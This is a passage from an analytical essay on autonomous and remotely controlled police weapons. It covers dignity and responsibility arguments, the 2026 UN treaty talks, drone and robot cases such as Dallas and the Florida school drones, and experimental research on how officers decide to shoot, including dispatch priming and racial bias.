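One reply is that keeping the decision human could lead to more wrongful deaths. Suppose that in a bad flood human patrols would wrongly kill three residents and machines would wrongly kill one. Two more people would then die because the decision was kept human, and they probably wouldn't feel that this respected their dignity. Human Rights Watch does not say how many extra deaths it would accept to keep the decision human. It seems to treat dignity as something that nobody may trade against numbers of lives. That is a respectable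 moral position, but it would lead to many avoidable deaths if machines ever became much safer than people.

Another reply is that humans often kill without deliberating either. An artillery crew rarely knows who is in the trench it shells. An officer who fires at a shape in the dark half a second after seeing it has not reflected on the worth of the person's life. Heyns allowed for this when he objected that delegation prevents deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". Human Rights Watch could still insist that the officer might have hesitated to take a life, and that a machine cannot recognise what taking a life means.

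The two replies narrow the dignity argument without refuting it. It is strongest where someone has time to think about the individual, as the patrol does while seven people walk 150 metres, and weakest where nobody would have had that time. It also applies less clearly to pepper gel or a Taser, because Human Rights Watch builds it around killing. Amnesty calls all autonomous force in policing dehumanising but barely explains why non-lethal force would be. Blanchard's concern with domination seems a better basis for that conclusion, because a man driven back from a bridge by a machine has nobody to plead with or explain himself to, even if he is unhurt.

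### Who answers for a wrongful shot

If a police robot killed one of the seven and the rifle turned out to be an oar, punishing the robot would be pointless. Anyone who had used or built it to kill unlawfully would probably be criminally liable. Human Rights Watch describes a responsibility gap in the remaining cases, where no human intended or foresaw the killing.

The operator who switched the robot on did not choose the victim, and if the software is opaque, she could not have predicted the shot. Under the UN principles, superior officers are responsible if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were using force unlawfully and did not do everything in their power to prevent, suppress or report it. Human Rights Watch considers applying this doctrine to the operator as the robot's commander and concludes that it does not fit, because she could not foresee or prevent the robot's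 actions and cannot punish it afterwards.

Programmers and manufacturers are also hard to hold responsible. Human Rights Watch describes two exceptions in American law that often protect defence contractors from lawsuits. One applies when the US government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. The other covers harm from authorised military action. Few victims have the money or technical information to win such a lawsuit. Human Rights Watch also quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who compares blaming programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

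The gap looks smaller for the decision to deploy the robot than for the decision to shoot. A police chief who sends out a machine that wrongly flags 2% of harmless people, and lets it fire on its own alarms, can foresee that it will hit some residents even if she cannot foresee which ones, so "should have known" describes her well. She could have prevented the harm by limiting where the machine operated or by leaving it unarmed, and if she keeps the other robots running after the first wrongful shot, she has failed to suppress it. Holding her responsible does not require punishing a robot. If she deployed the machine without testing it, she was at fault before it fired.

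Under product liability law in many legal systems, the victim of a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The two American exceptions cover products built to specifications the US government approved and products the military uses in combat. They fit policing poorly, since a town police force that buys a robot from a catalogue meets neither condition. The state still owes reparations too when one of its machines shoots someone.

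These rules would not lead to a conviction for the killing itself if everyone had taken reasonable care. Human officers who make reasonable mistakes often avoid conviction too, and the standard set in *Graham v. Connor* is meant to protect them. But investigators can question an officer about what she saw, and prosecutors can charge her if she lied or fired without cause, as they eventually charged the New Orleans police who shot unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge after Hurricane Katrina. A robot's logs may be more complete than an officer's memory, but they may not show why a neural network labelled an oar as a rifle.

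The gap therefore depends partly on technology and partly on legislation. A perfect machine would commit no wrongful killings for anyone to answer for. For an imperfect one, a legislature could make the police force liable whether or not anyone was at fault. Human Rights Watch objects that holding makers liable would often be unfair, because they have little control over how others use their products, and that operators might take more risks if they expected the makers to pay. Both points are good reasons to put liability on the police first. In a joint appeal in August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC made the more modest claim that responsibility for errors becomes "harder to establish". That seems right, because the police, the maker and the supplier of the data could each blame the others.

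### The treaty talks of 2026

Diplomats have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. In early September 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted a report by consensus after three years of work. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report characterises these weapons, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply.

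To reach consensus, governments accepted changes that Russia, the United States and some other countries insisted on. These removed references to ethics, design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The Red Cross had asked governments in August to keep the requirements on predictability and explainability, and to add a ban on weapons that a person's presence can trigger. Countries still disagree about what the agreed text means. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that human control need not mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

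Russia's view resembles the US government's. Russia's delegate argues that existing law fully covers these weapons, that nobody has made a convincing case for new restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Most governments disagree. In October, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution that, as the Red Cross describes it, calls for negotiating an instrument. But A News explains that the convention operates by consensus, so a few countries can block what most others support.

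The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), that effort fell short, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Early on 21 November, the conference instead told the experts to develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and to recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

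Even a binding treaty might change nothing for the patrol on the flooded road, because the convention deals with armed conflict. A 2001 amendment to its first article extended it to civil wars but expressly excluded riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence". A new protocol could set a wider scope, and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for references to human rights law. But the late changes in September confined the experts' text to humanitarian law, and the new mandate has the same focus.

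A treaty could still affect policing indirectly. If governments agreed not to develop autonomous weapons that target people, as the Red Cross proposes, police would have fewer of them to buy. A ban only on their use in war would not have that effect. For example, states have outlawed tear gas as a method of warfare, but their police still use it on crowds.

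## The case for limited delegation

Supporters of a middle view argue that the steps of the decision carry different risks, so a machine may be fit for some steps but not others. On the flooded road, the patrol could let software search the drone's pictures for weapons and still decide for itself whether to shoot.

The case for limited delegation covers four arrangements. Some machines only inform officers. Others could block a use of force but never start one. Remotely controlled robots carry a weapon that an officer operates from a distance, which keeps the officer out of danger without delegating any judgement. Automated less-lethal weapons would choose a target and apply force themselves, on the theory that using pepper gel on the wrong person is a less serious mistake than shooting them.

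### Machines that only inform

Some American police departments now send a drone to an emergency call ahead of the officers, which they call "drone as first responder". On 14 January 2026, police in Everett, Washington, received a report of a man pointing what seemed to be a gun at passers-by. My Everett News' *Everett Police Share Drone Footage of Man Threatening People* (2026) reports that the drone reached the area just before the officers did, and its operator saw that the object was a lighter. The man then pointed it at the first officer to arrive. In KIRO 7's *Everett police say ‘Drone as First Responder’ program is helping protect community*, a police drone pilot explained that the officer already knew it was a lighter.

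A better-known case from Redmond, in the same state, is less clear. A caller reported three teenagers in ski masks pointing guns at people and cars. Axon, which sells drone systems to police, says that the drone identified the weapons as airsoft guns, replicas that fire plastic pellets, and that this dramatically changed the officers' approach. KIRO 7's *Police use drone to help stop teens with airsoft guns* reports instead that the pilot saw a teenager carry what looked like a rifle and later drop it in a flower bed, and that police learned only afterwards that the guns were replicas.

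If KIRO 7's report is right, the drone helped by showing where the boys were and that one of them had put his gun down, but its pictures also seemed to confirm the caller's mistake. The main weakness of a machine that only provides information is that it can make such mistakes more convincing. An officer who hears "the drone can see a rifle" will probably arrive more certain that there is a rifle than one who has heard only a frightened caller, even if the camera cannot tell a rifle from a replica or an oar.

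Police forces also have little reason to publicise the calls on which a drone misled them, so success stories are weak evidence of the overall effect on force. Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist and former police officer, has run the first randomised trials of these drones. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* describes 652 flights by the police of Montgomery County, Maryland. The median drone arrived 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for a patrol, and in 19.5% of deployments the pilot decided that no officer needed to attend. Officers cannot shoot anyone on a call they do not attend, but the calls a pilot can close from the air are probably not the ones where they would have fired.

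Mourtgos has studied the effect on force in a second police department, but in September 2026 he still called the safety evidence anecdotal (South Seattle Emerald, *The Roundup*, 2026). A San Francisco police trial registered in spring 2026 (Coles, *Trial Phoenix*, 2026) will not settle the matter either, because it covers lower-priority calls and does not list use of force as an outcome.

In Everett, a person looked at the picture and recognised the lighter. Police may not be able to give each image that much attention for long. Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, argues in Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026) that one pilot per drone will not scale to a whole city, and he says that more than 100 agencies can already fly several drones per operator. An operator with four screens will look less closely at each one, and police will be tempted to let software label the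 objects. The software would still only provide information, but it would be classifying objects as well as detecting them.

### Machines that can only block force

Warships have long had guns with cut-outs that stop them firing when the barrel swings across the ship's own deck. A lock on a police weapon would follow the same principle but be much harder to build, because it would have to detect a child in the line of fire or a man raising his hands. Arkin's ethical governor applies such a lock to software's decisions to fire, and engineers could also fit one to a gun that an officer fires.

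Suppose that an officer and a machine each mistake 5% of harmless people for gunmen and fail to recognise 5% of real gunmen, and that their mistakes are independent. If the machine can only block the officer's shots, the share of harmless people in danger falls from 5% with the officer alone to 0.25%, but the share of gunmen whom nobody stops rises from 5% to 9.75%. If either can fire without the other's agreement, 9.75% of harmless people are in danger and 0.25% of gunmen go unstopped.

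So the arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer a lock, but the two machines differ in whom they assess. A machine that can fire assesses everyone in its view, and after a flood nearly all of them are harmless. A lock assesses only the few people at whom an officer has already tried to shoot, so it can make at most one mistake per attempt. Its mistakes are also easier to repair. A shot cannot be undone, but an officer whose rifle will not fire can take cover, shout, or step sideways and try again.

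The law also supports limited delegation. States have a duty to protect people from attackers, but they need a justification for every shot. Most objections to autonomous weapons are also weaker here, because an officer has looked at the person and chosen to shoot. Nobody is selected to be killed on the basis of a profile, and the officer can be held accountable for the shot.

Blocking shots can still lead to deaths. Suppose officers pull the trigger 100 times, 90 times at attackers and 10 times at harmless people, and the lock stops eight of the ten wrong shots and 5% of the justified ones, or 4.5. If every shot would have killed, the lock saves eight harmless people. It loses more lives than it saves if the attackers it shields go on to kill more than about 1.8 people each. A gunman in a school cafeteria could easily kill that many, though a man swinging an iron bar outside a relief depot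 probably wouldn't. A lock that forbids firing towards children would also protect the gunman most where he has the most potential victims around him.

These invented figures also favor the lock by assuming it catches most of the officers' mistakes. If the officer and the lock both rely on a dim picture in which an oar looks like a rifle, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Officers might also take less care if they expect the lock to catch their errors. Designers could add an override, such as a second, deliberate squeeze of the trigger, which would turn the lock into a warning. That seems better for sudden attacks, though the second squeeze takes time, and a frightened officer may squeeze twice out of habit.

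### Remote control by a person

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot 12 police officers in Dallas, killing five, and then barricaded himself in a building. Police put a pound of C4 explosive on a bomb-disposal robot, steered it to him and set off the charge. Daily Herald's *Officials* reports that the police chief, David Brown, chose this method because negotiations had failed and he wanted to end the threat to his officers. A grand jury declined to charge the officers, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*.

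In Dallas in 2016, American police killed by remote control for the first time. Wanebo (2019), a law review comment on the case, treats the robot as an extension of the officer controlling it. On this view, courts should judge its use as they would the use of a rifle. Stanley (2016), in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, agrees that the choice of weapon generally makes no legal difference.

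The advantage of using the robot was that nobody had to walk towards a man who had just shot 12 people. But the same distance weakens the usual justification for force, which is that somebody is in imminent danger. The law professor Elizabeth Joh makes this point about armed police drones in Stanford CIS's *Taser Explores Concept of Drone Armed With Stun Gun for Police Use*. Brown said that other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger, according to the Future of Life Institute. Storming the building would certainly have put them in danger. Whether they would have been in danger if they had stayed behind cover and watched Johnson through a robot's camera depends on whether he could still shoot anyone from where he was. He had told negotiators that he would kill more officers. The legality of remote killing depends on how dangerous it was to wait, even in a case as favourable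 to it as this one.

Distance also changes what the operator perceives. Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, describes the view of some defenders of remote force that a person out of danger can take in more information and choose less forceful options. Stanley replies that a remote officer loses the all-round awareness of someone on the scene and may have a degraded signal. Both may be right, since a remote officer sees less of the scene but has more time to study what is visible.

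In 2022 San Francisco had to decide whether its police could send in a robot with an explosive charge, as Dallas police had done. A California law requires elected authorities to approve certain police equipment, and on 29 November the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that allowed it. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) called this a last resort for saving innocent lives and said that only three of the department's most senior officers could authorise it. The department also ruled out fitting its robots with guns.

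A week later, after protests about militarised and automated policing, the board unanimously reversed itself, as Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) reported. The ban was temporary, and *In reversal, San Francisco bans police from using robots with lethal force* (Crowe, 2022) noted that the question went back to a committee. The supervisors had learned how many residents disliked the idea, but they had no new evidence about how well such robots work. Public opposition is a legitimate reason for an elected board to change its mind, but it doesn't help predict whether the robots would save lives.

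### Drones in a Florida school

Campus Guardian Angel, a company based in Austin, Texas, combines remote control with less-lethal force. Its drones went into service at Deltona High School in Florida in the autumn of 2026. Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026) reports that 39 drones are planned for the school. They are stored in boxes in places such as the gym and the cafeteria, and for now they cover only part of the school, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*.

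Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes how people in Austin, more than 1,000 miles away, respond when a member of school staff presses a panic button. One tracks the attacker, another searches the school's cameras, and pilots, some of them professional drone racers, fly the drones. A tactical commander, usually with hostage rescue experience, works with them. If a pupil is walking down a corridor with a gun, the operators can try to talk to the pupil through the drone's radio. If someone is already shooting, the operators ram the attacker with a drone or spray pepper gel. The company told Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) that artificial intelligence does not operate the drones.

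The argument for the system is speed. Justin Marston, the company's chief executive, says that most mass shootings are over within two minutes, and he had the idea partly because of the long police delay at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The company aims to launch drones within five seconds of an alert, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate them within 60. Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* reports that the company will ask local police for permission to use force but will not wait for approval in an emergency.

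A person approves each use of force in this system, but in the hardest cases that person may be a company employee in another state, acting without a police officer's agreement. This matters to anyone reassured by having "a human in the loop." Waiting for an officer to agree could defeat the purpose of a 15-second response. Still, a school district that buys the system is also handing over police authority, and it should settle in advance what training the pilots need and who answers for their mistakes.

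Marston acknowledges that nobody has used the drones in a real shooting. In demonstrations they have circled a dummy until an officer came in. In a real shooting, an operator would have to find one armed person among hundreds of running teenagers, and that person might be a plain-clothes officer. The drones cannot break through doors or some windows, and a gunman could shoot them down. Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant, sees a high risk of unintended consequences. Broward County's school district, which is part of Florida's pilot programme, says it has not evaluated or authorised any specific drone capability, including pepper spray.

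A mistake would usually do less harm than a police bullet, but the harm could still be serious. The drones weigh about two pounds and can hit someone at 60 miles an hour, with nearly three times the energy of a 90-mile-an-hour baseball pitch.

### Automated less-lethal force

The Florida system would become an automated weapon if software chose the target and released the gel. This has some appeal because software needs no link to Austin, so it would keep working on the flooded road when the radios failed. A middle position might therefore let machines use force from which victims usually recover, but allow only people to fire guns.

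Companies have been moving toward automated force for years. The Intercept (2015) described a British report on fully and semi-automatic devices for firing tear gas at crowds from a distance. The researchers feared that governments would blanket peaceful demonstrations with gas. In 2022 Axon announced a human-operated Taser drone for stopping mass shooters. Axon paused the project within days, as most of its ethics board resigned.

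The weakness of using a milder weapon is that its owner may accept weaker evidence before firing. If the detector from the flooded town released pepper gel at every alarm, it would hit about 200 harmless residents along with nine attackers. Few police chiefs would let it shoot people with that many false alarms, but some might let it spray them. The term "less-lethal" also describes the gel's effects on dry land. In a flood, someone blinded by it on a raised road with deep water on both sides could drown.

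### Whether easier force means more force

Stanley worries most that police will overuse armed robots. He expects the problem to be worse with robots armed with Tasers or tear gas, because officers think less is at stake and may use them in riots, where it is hard to aim at the right people.

The best evidence on less-lethal weapons comes from a randomised experiment in an English police force between June 2016 and June 2017. Researchers compared 400 front-line shifts that included an officer carrying a Taser to 400 shifts without one. Officers with Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on the Taser-free shifts. Colleagues on the same shifts who had no Taser used force 19% more often, so the weapon's presence seems to have changed behaviour well beyond its own use. The experiment does not establish how much of the extra force was unjustified, but the sociologist Michael Sierra-Arévalo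 found that American officers connect the Taser's reputation for safety with excessive force by young, inexperienced colleagues.

Those officers were face to face with the public, so neither study measures the effect of distance. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, describes the fear that police will use force more readily against a figure on a screen. It also notes that American police had not killed anyone else by robot since Dallas. That is some evidence against the prediction that police will overuse force, because many departments own robots they could adapt as Dallas did. It is much weaker evidence about pepper gel, because a department could use it every week without making national news.

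Police also have little experience with armed drones. Mourtgos told the South Seattle Emerald that he knew of no department that had tried to arm one. He believes federal law forbids dangerous weapons on drones but may allow a Taser or pepper spray, which many jurisdictions have banned separately. Homeland Security Newswire's *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* warns that restraint currently depends more on manufacturers' ethics than on legislation. It also reports that Skydio's chief executive, answering a question about the military, called it misguided for companies to ban such uses.

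Legislators disagree about how strictly to limit police robots' use of force. A New York City bill would ban the police from arming robots but would not apply to drones, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. California's governor vetoed a state bill because he thought police sometimes need remotely operated robots for less-lethal force, Governing reports. The Policing Project wants a moratorium on all force by police robots, including threats, while a task force studies the issue. The moratorium would not apply to cameras and locks, and it seems reasonable given how little anyone knows about how distance affects officers' use of force. Researchers could still study this during a moratorium by putting officers through the same simulated encounters, some in person and some through a drone's camera, and counting how often each group used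 force on harmless people.

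## How people judge threats in seconds

Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, tested how a false report affects a decision to shoot. He put 306 serving officers from 18 police agencies in a training simulator, where they carried guns that fired lasers and faced a man on a large screen. Every officer first heard a recorded dispatch call about a possible trespass, with a description of the man. Taylor randomly assigned officers to hear no update, an update that the man "appeared to be holding a gun", or an update that he "appeared to be talking on a cellphone".

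In some versions of the video the man pulled out a gun. In others he quickly pulled a phone from his pocket, and *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a press release from Taylor's university, reports how many officers then shot him:

| What the officers had heard | Share who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| Trespass call, then "appeared to be holding a gun" | 62% |
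| Trespass call only | 28% |
| Trespass call, then "appeared to be talking on a cellphone" | 6% |

Taylor calls this effect dispatch priming. The false report more than doubled the wrong shots, and the accurate one prevented most of them. Officers who ignored their dispatchers would avoid the risk of false reports but lose the large benefit of accurate ones. Most officers seem to have been trying to judge the threat correctly. Taylor argues that they were not simply protecting themselves, because then those who expected a phone would have fired more often too.

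The officers did not notice that the dispatcher had influenced them. When Taylor asked them afterwards why they had or hadn't fired, they often mentioned how the man brought the object out of his pocket, but none mentioned the dispatcher, according to Inlander's *Study: Cops with erroneous dispatch information more likely to shoot in error*. This weakens the argument that humans should make the decision because an investigator can ask them to explain it, since an officer's honest answer may leave out the main cause.

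Taylor attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to a first interpretation and overlook whatever contradicts it. The whole crew of the USS Vincennes made a similar error, known as scenario fulfilment.

Real officers often receive such reports. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, estimated from the Guardian's database of police shootings that officers had information from a dispatcher in 64% of cases, and information about whether the person was armed in 55%. Callers mistake harmless objects for weapons, and some invent a weapon to make the police come faster. Details can also get lost before they reach the officers. In November 2014 a caller told a dispatcher in Cleveland that someone on a playground swing was pointing a gun at people, but that the gun was "probably fake" and its owner "probably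 a juvenile". The officers sent there did not hear about these doubts, and one of them shot Tamir Rice, who was 12 and had an airsoft pistol, within seconds of arriving. Johnson (2017), in *Dispatch Information and Police Use of Force*, suggests that the officers might not have fired if they had known. After a flood, a rumour can mislead a patrol in the same way, even if no dispatcher makes a mistake.

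### How evidence builds up to a shot

Psychologists often explain fast decisions with a sequential sampling model, which treats a decision as a running score. The score starts at a point that depends on what the officer already expects. Each moment of looking adds a little evidence for or against shooting. This evidence is noisy, because a phone can look like a gun for an instant, but on average it moves the score towards the right answer. The officer fires if the score reaches an upper threshold and decides not to if it reaches a lower one.

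Suppose an officer is looking at a man with a phone. Each glance adds one point if the object looks like a gun and subtracts one if it doesn't, and the phone looks like a gun in 40% of glances. She starts at zero, shoots at +3 and holds fire at −3. The chance that she shoots him is

(rˢ − 1) / (rⁿ − 1)

where r is the ratio of phone-like to gun-like glances (0.6/0.4 = 1.5), s is the distance from her starting score down to the lower threshold (3), and n is the distance between the thresholds (6). This comes to 23%. The table shows what happens if a false report gives her a head start towards shooting, if haste makes her settle for less evidence, or if poor light makes each glance less informative.

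| Situation | Starting score | Thresholds | Glances in which the phone looks like a gun | Chance that she shoots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 0 | ±3 | 40% | 23% |
| False report of a gun | +1 | ±3 | 40% | 39% |
| Haste | 0 | ±2 | 40% | 31% |
| Poor light | 0 | ±3 | 45% | 35% |
| All three | +1 | ±2 | 45% | 67% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how three modest handicaps can together nearly triple the errors. Haste and poor light make both false alarms and misses more common, whereas the head start from a report of a gun increases false alarms but reduces misses. If the man really has a gun, and it looks like one in 60% of glances, the head start cuts the chance that the officer wrongly holds fire from 23% to 12%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often such reports are true.

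Lowering the thresholds saves the officer time, cutting the average number of glances in the example from about eight to about four. *Shoot or Don't Shoot? Tactical Gaze Control and Visual Attention Training* (2022) describes an experiment in which people holding a gun pointed at the ground took 360 milliseconds on average to raise it and fire. Officers who were already aiming at them needed 380 milliseconds to shoot back. An officer in the open who waits to see the gun come up may well be too late, so low thresholds can be a reasonable response to a dangerous position.

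Some of the model's parts correspond to things experimenters can change. In *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2018) found that people's thresholds rose when they had more time to respond, and that evidence built up more slowly when the guns were blurred.

### What a warning does to the evidence

Johnson and colleagues used the model to find out which part of the decision a dispatcher's message changes. They used the standard laboratory task, in which people see photographs of men holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a wallet or a drink can, and have 650 milliseconds to press a button marked "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before each photograph, participants read a short message about the man. He was armed 75% of the time when the message described him as armed and 25% of the time when it did not mention a weapon.

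In one of their experiments, officers who had read a warning that the man was armed shot 21.7% of the unarmed men and failed to shoot 14.5% of the armed ones. Without the warning, they shot 13.3% of the unarmed men and failed to shoot 25.0% of the armed ones. The warning led to fewer misses but more false alarms, as the example predicts. The effect on false alarms is much smaller than in Taylor's trial, perhaps because these officers knew that the warnings were sometimes wrong and saw that happen repeatedly.

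The warning moved the starting point slightly away from shooting among both students and officers, although the researchers had expected the opposite. It also changed how fast the evidence moved the score. After a correct warning, a gun pushed the score towards shooting faster, and after a false one, a harmless object pushed it away more slowly.

Error rates alone could not have shown this. In the invented example, if the false report left the starting score at zero but made the phone look like a gun in 46% of glances instead of 40%, the officer would shoot 38% of the time, almost exactly as often as with the head start. Response times can distinguish the two cases, because a head start affects the quickest decisions most, while slanted evidence keeps affecting the decision for as long as the person looks.

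An officer who knew she was leaning towards shooting could compensate by demanding more evidence. If a phone looked more like a gun to her than it should, she would find that harder to correct for, and advice to keep an open mind may not help much. Such a change in perception would also explain why Taylor's officers talked about the man's movement. They may have described accurately what they saw, without knowing that the message had affected how it looked to them.

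The unexpected result could have meant that the starting point was a poor measure of bias, so Johnson and colleagues tested it on 102 students by changing the rewards. In one block of trials, students gained 25 points for shooting an armed man and lost 5 for shooting an unarmed one. In the other, they gained 5 for shooting an armed man and lost 25 for shooting an unarmed one. When the rewards favoured shooting, the starting point did move towards shooting, and the students shot 38.7% of unarmed men, compared with 20.6% in the other block. The rewards also changed how they interpreted the evidence. If police officers respond similarly, a department that punishes hesitation more than wrongful shots could affect what its officers see as well as what they choose to do.

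In the first experiment, police officers made mistakes on 15.1% of trials and students on 21.2%. The officers were better at telling guns from harmless objects, and they required somewhat more evidence before deciding. They responded more slowly, largely because they needed more time to take in the picture and press the button, which may reflect their age. The comparison cannot show whether the officers did better because of their training or because careful people tend to become police officers.

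### The dispute over racial bias

Researchers first used the button task to study race, and untrained people often show racial bias in it. When Johnson and colleagues gave students no information in advance, the students shot 23.1% of unarmed Black men and 18.3% of unarmed White men. In the model, a harmless object gave the students weaker evidence against shooting when a Black man held it than when a White man did.

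Officers who received no information showed no reliable racial difference in whom they shot. But they started out closer to a decision to shoot when the man was Black, and the researchers think the officers' caution kept this from affecting many decisions. If so, the bias could reappear when officers are rushed. Accurate information about the man's race, given two seconds beforehand, removed the bias in both groups. However, the experiment tested only about 50 officers in each condition, and police radio descriptions of suspects are not always accurate.

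*The Consequences of Race for Police Officers' Responses to Criminal Suspects* (Plant and Peruche, 2005) found that other officers were at first more likely to mistakenly shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white suspects, but that extensive practice removed the difference.

James, James and Vila found the opposite in *The Reverse Racism Effect* (2016). They tested 80 patrol officers from Spokane in a simulator with life-size videos and modified handguns. The officers took about 200 milliseconds longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White ones. They shot unarmed White suspects in 54 of 387 scenarios (14%) and unarmed Black suspects in 2 of 274 (1%). Yet 96% of the officers associated Black faces with weapons in a separate test of unconscious associations, and their scores did not predict whom they shot. The researchers think that officers hesitate because they fear the social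 and legal consequences of shooting a Black person.

One explanation for the disagreement is that the button task measures a different decision from the one police make. Participants have to press a button whether or not they want to shoot, while an officer who decides not to fire can do nothing. The photographs don't show how the suspect behaves or what he says. Participants are also supposed to shoot anyone with a gun, whereas police may shoot only someone who is dangerous. Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson acknowledge most of these limits in their own work with the task.

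Buttons cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest simulator study, Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues' *Modeling Police Officers’ Deadly Force Decisions in an Immersive Shooting Simulator* (2025), also found bias against Black suspects. It tested 659 Milwaukee officers with realistic handguns. The officers were more likely to mistakenly shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed White ones, but only when the suspects were not antagonistic. As with the students in the button task, the difference arose in how officers interpreted the evidence once the object was visible. Replication Index's *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (2025), a critical blog post written with ChatGPT, estimates that the risk for unarmed, non-threatening Black suspects was about 1.5 times that for White ones, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 2.

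The choice of videos may account for some of the conflict. Pleskac and colleagues report in their supplementary material that, in Milwaukee, the scenario and the individual suspect explained more of the variation in shooting decisions (19% and 12%) than the individual officer did (7%). If one actor reaches into his jacket a little faster than another, the difference in how officers respond can look like an effect of race. James and colleagues matched their videos for language, clothing and movement, but they checked statistically for clustering only by officer, not by video. James, Vila and Daratha (2013) had obtained a similar result earlier in *Results From Experimental Trials Testing Participant Responses*, but they used videos from the same set of 60, so any peculiarity in the acting could have affected both studies.

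The Milwaukee researchers allowed for differences between scenarios and suspects, so their result deserves more weight. It is still far from settled, because they had not predicted the pattern and their comparison of calm suspects relied on one Black and one White actor in each of eight scenarios. They acknowledge that how suspects behaved in particular scenarios may partly explain the result.

The officers in Spokane may also have behaved carefully because researchers were watching. James and colleagues doubt this, because nobody had told the officers that the study was about race. They also argue that officers on the street are recorded by body cameras and watched by bystanders. This second argument is stronger for a city centre at noon than for a dark road in a flood.

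Records of real shootings do not resolve the dispute. In *UAlbany study examines racial and ethnic disparities in fatal police shootings* (Willard, 2026), Shawn Bushway, who co-wrote a recent analysis of shootings between 2015 and 2020, says that police kill Black Americans at a higher rate than White Americans in every state, though the gap varies greatly. He thinks gun ownership is probably the main reason some states have more police shootings than others. Rates per resident measure how often police kill people in each group, but they also depend on whom the police stop and what happens during the stop, so they cannot show whether an officer would treat a Black man and a White man holding phones differently.

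A 2019 paper that reported no evidence of anti-Black disparities in fatal police shootings became a focus of debate. In 2020 its authors asked for its retraction, citing "continued misuse" in the media, according to Retraction Watch's *Authors of study on race and police killings ask for its retraction* (2020). Replication Index complains that Johnson and Cesario, two of its authors, already had the Milwaukee data, collected in 2017, when they published the paper, and that they should have said so.

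In these experiments, false reports had a larger effect than race. Officers in Taylor's study shot the man with the phone about ten times as often after a report of a gun as after a report of a phone. Outside the laboratory, however, the two influences are linked. If frightened callers are quicker to report a gun when they see a Black man, an officer with no racial bias will still shoot more unarmed Black men because she receives more false warnings about them.

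### Fear, fatigue and other people's shots

Fear seems to make officers rely more on what they expect. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot*, had 36 officers perform a shooting task under low and high anxiety. The officers shot surrendering suspects about 55% more often when anxious than when calm, according to *The Anxiety Bias*, Tactical Science's summary of the experiment. Their shots were also less accurate when they were anxious.

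Twenty of the officers wore eye trackers, and anxiety did not appear to change how they looked at the suspects. The mistakes therefore do not seem to have come from tunnel vision, a common explanation in which fear narrows a person's attention until she misses things at the edge of the scene. The researchers concluded that anxious officers acted more on expectations of threat and less on what was in front of them, which means an officer can shoot a suspect while looking straight at his empty hands.

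Other experiments suggest that fear can also disturb vision. In *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers* (2010), seven officers, a very small sample, faced an opponent who sometimes shot back with coloured soap cartridges. When the opponent shot back, the officers moved faster, made themselves smaller and shot less accurately. They also blinked more, so their eyes were closed more of the time. Li and Cui (2026), in *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, reviewed 15 eye-tracking studies, many of them also small, and concluded that stress may make people expect more threats and hold their gaze less steadily.

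There is less direct evidence about fatigue. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Ma and others as evidence that tiredness affects racial bias in the button task. CU Boulder's *Psychologists explore cops’ decision to shoot* (2021) describes a related experiment on mental load by researchers at that university and two others. Practice reduced racial bias in a shooting simulation, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers also taxed participants' working memory. On the third night of a flood, officers who are listening to a broken radio, watching a drone feed and counting people on a road may lose some of the benefit of their training for the same reason.

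The experiments above tested people one at a time, but police often work in groups, and one officer's shot can persuade the others that the threat is real. In 1999 four New York officers who were looking for a serial rapist stopped Amadou Diallo outside his home at night. He reached for his wallet, and they mistook it for a gun. One officer fell backwards as he fired, and his colleagues thought Diallo had shot him. The four officers fired 41 times and killed Diallo, who was unarmed.

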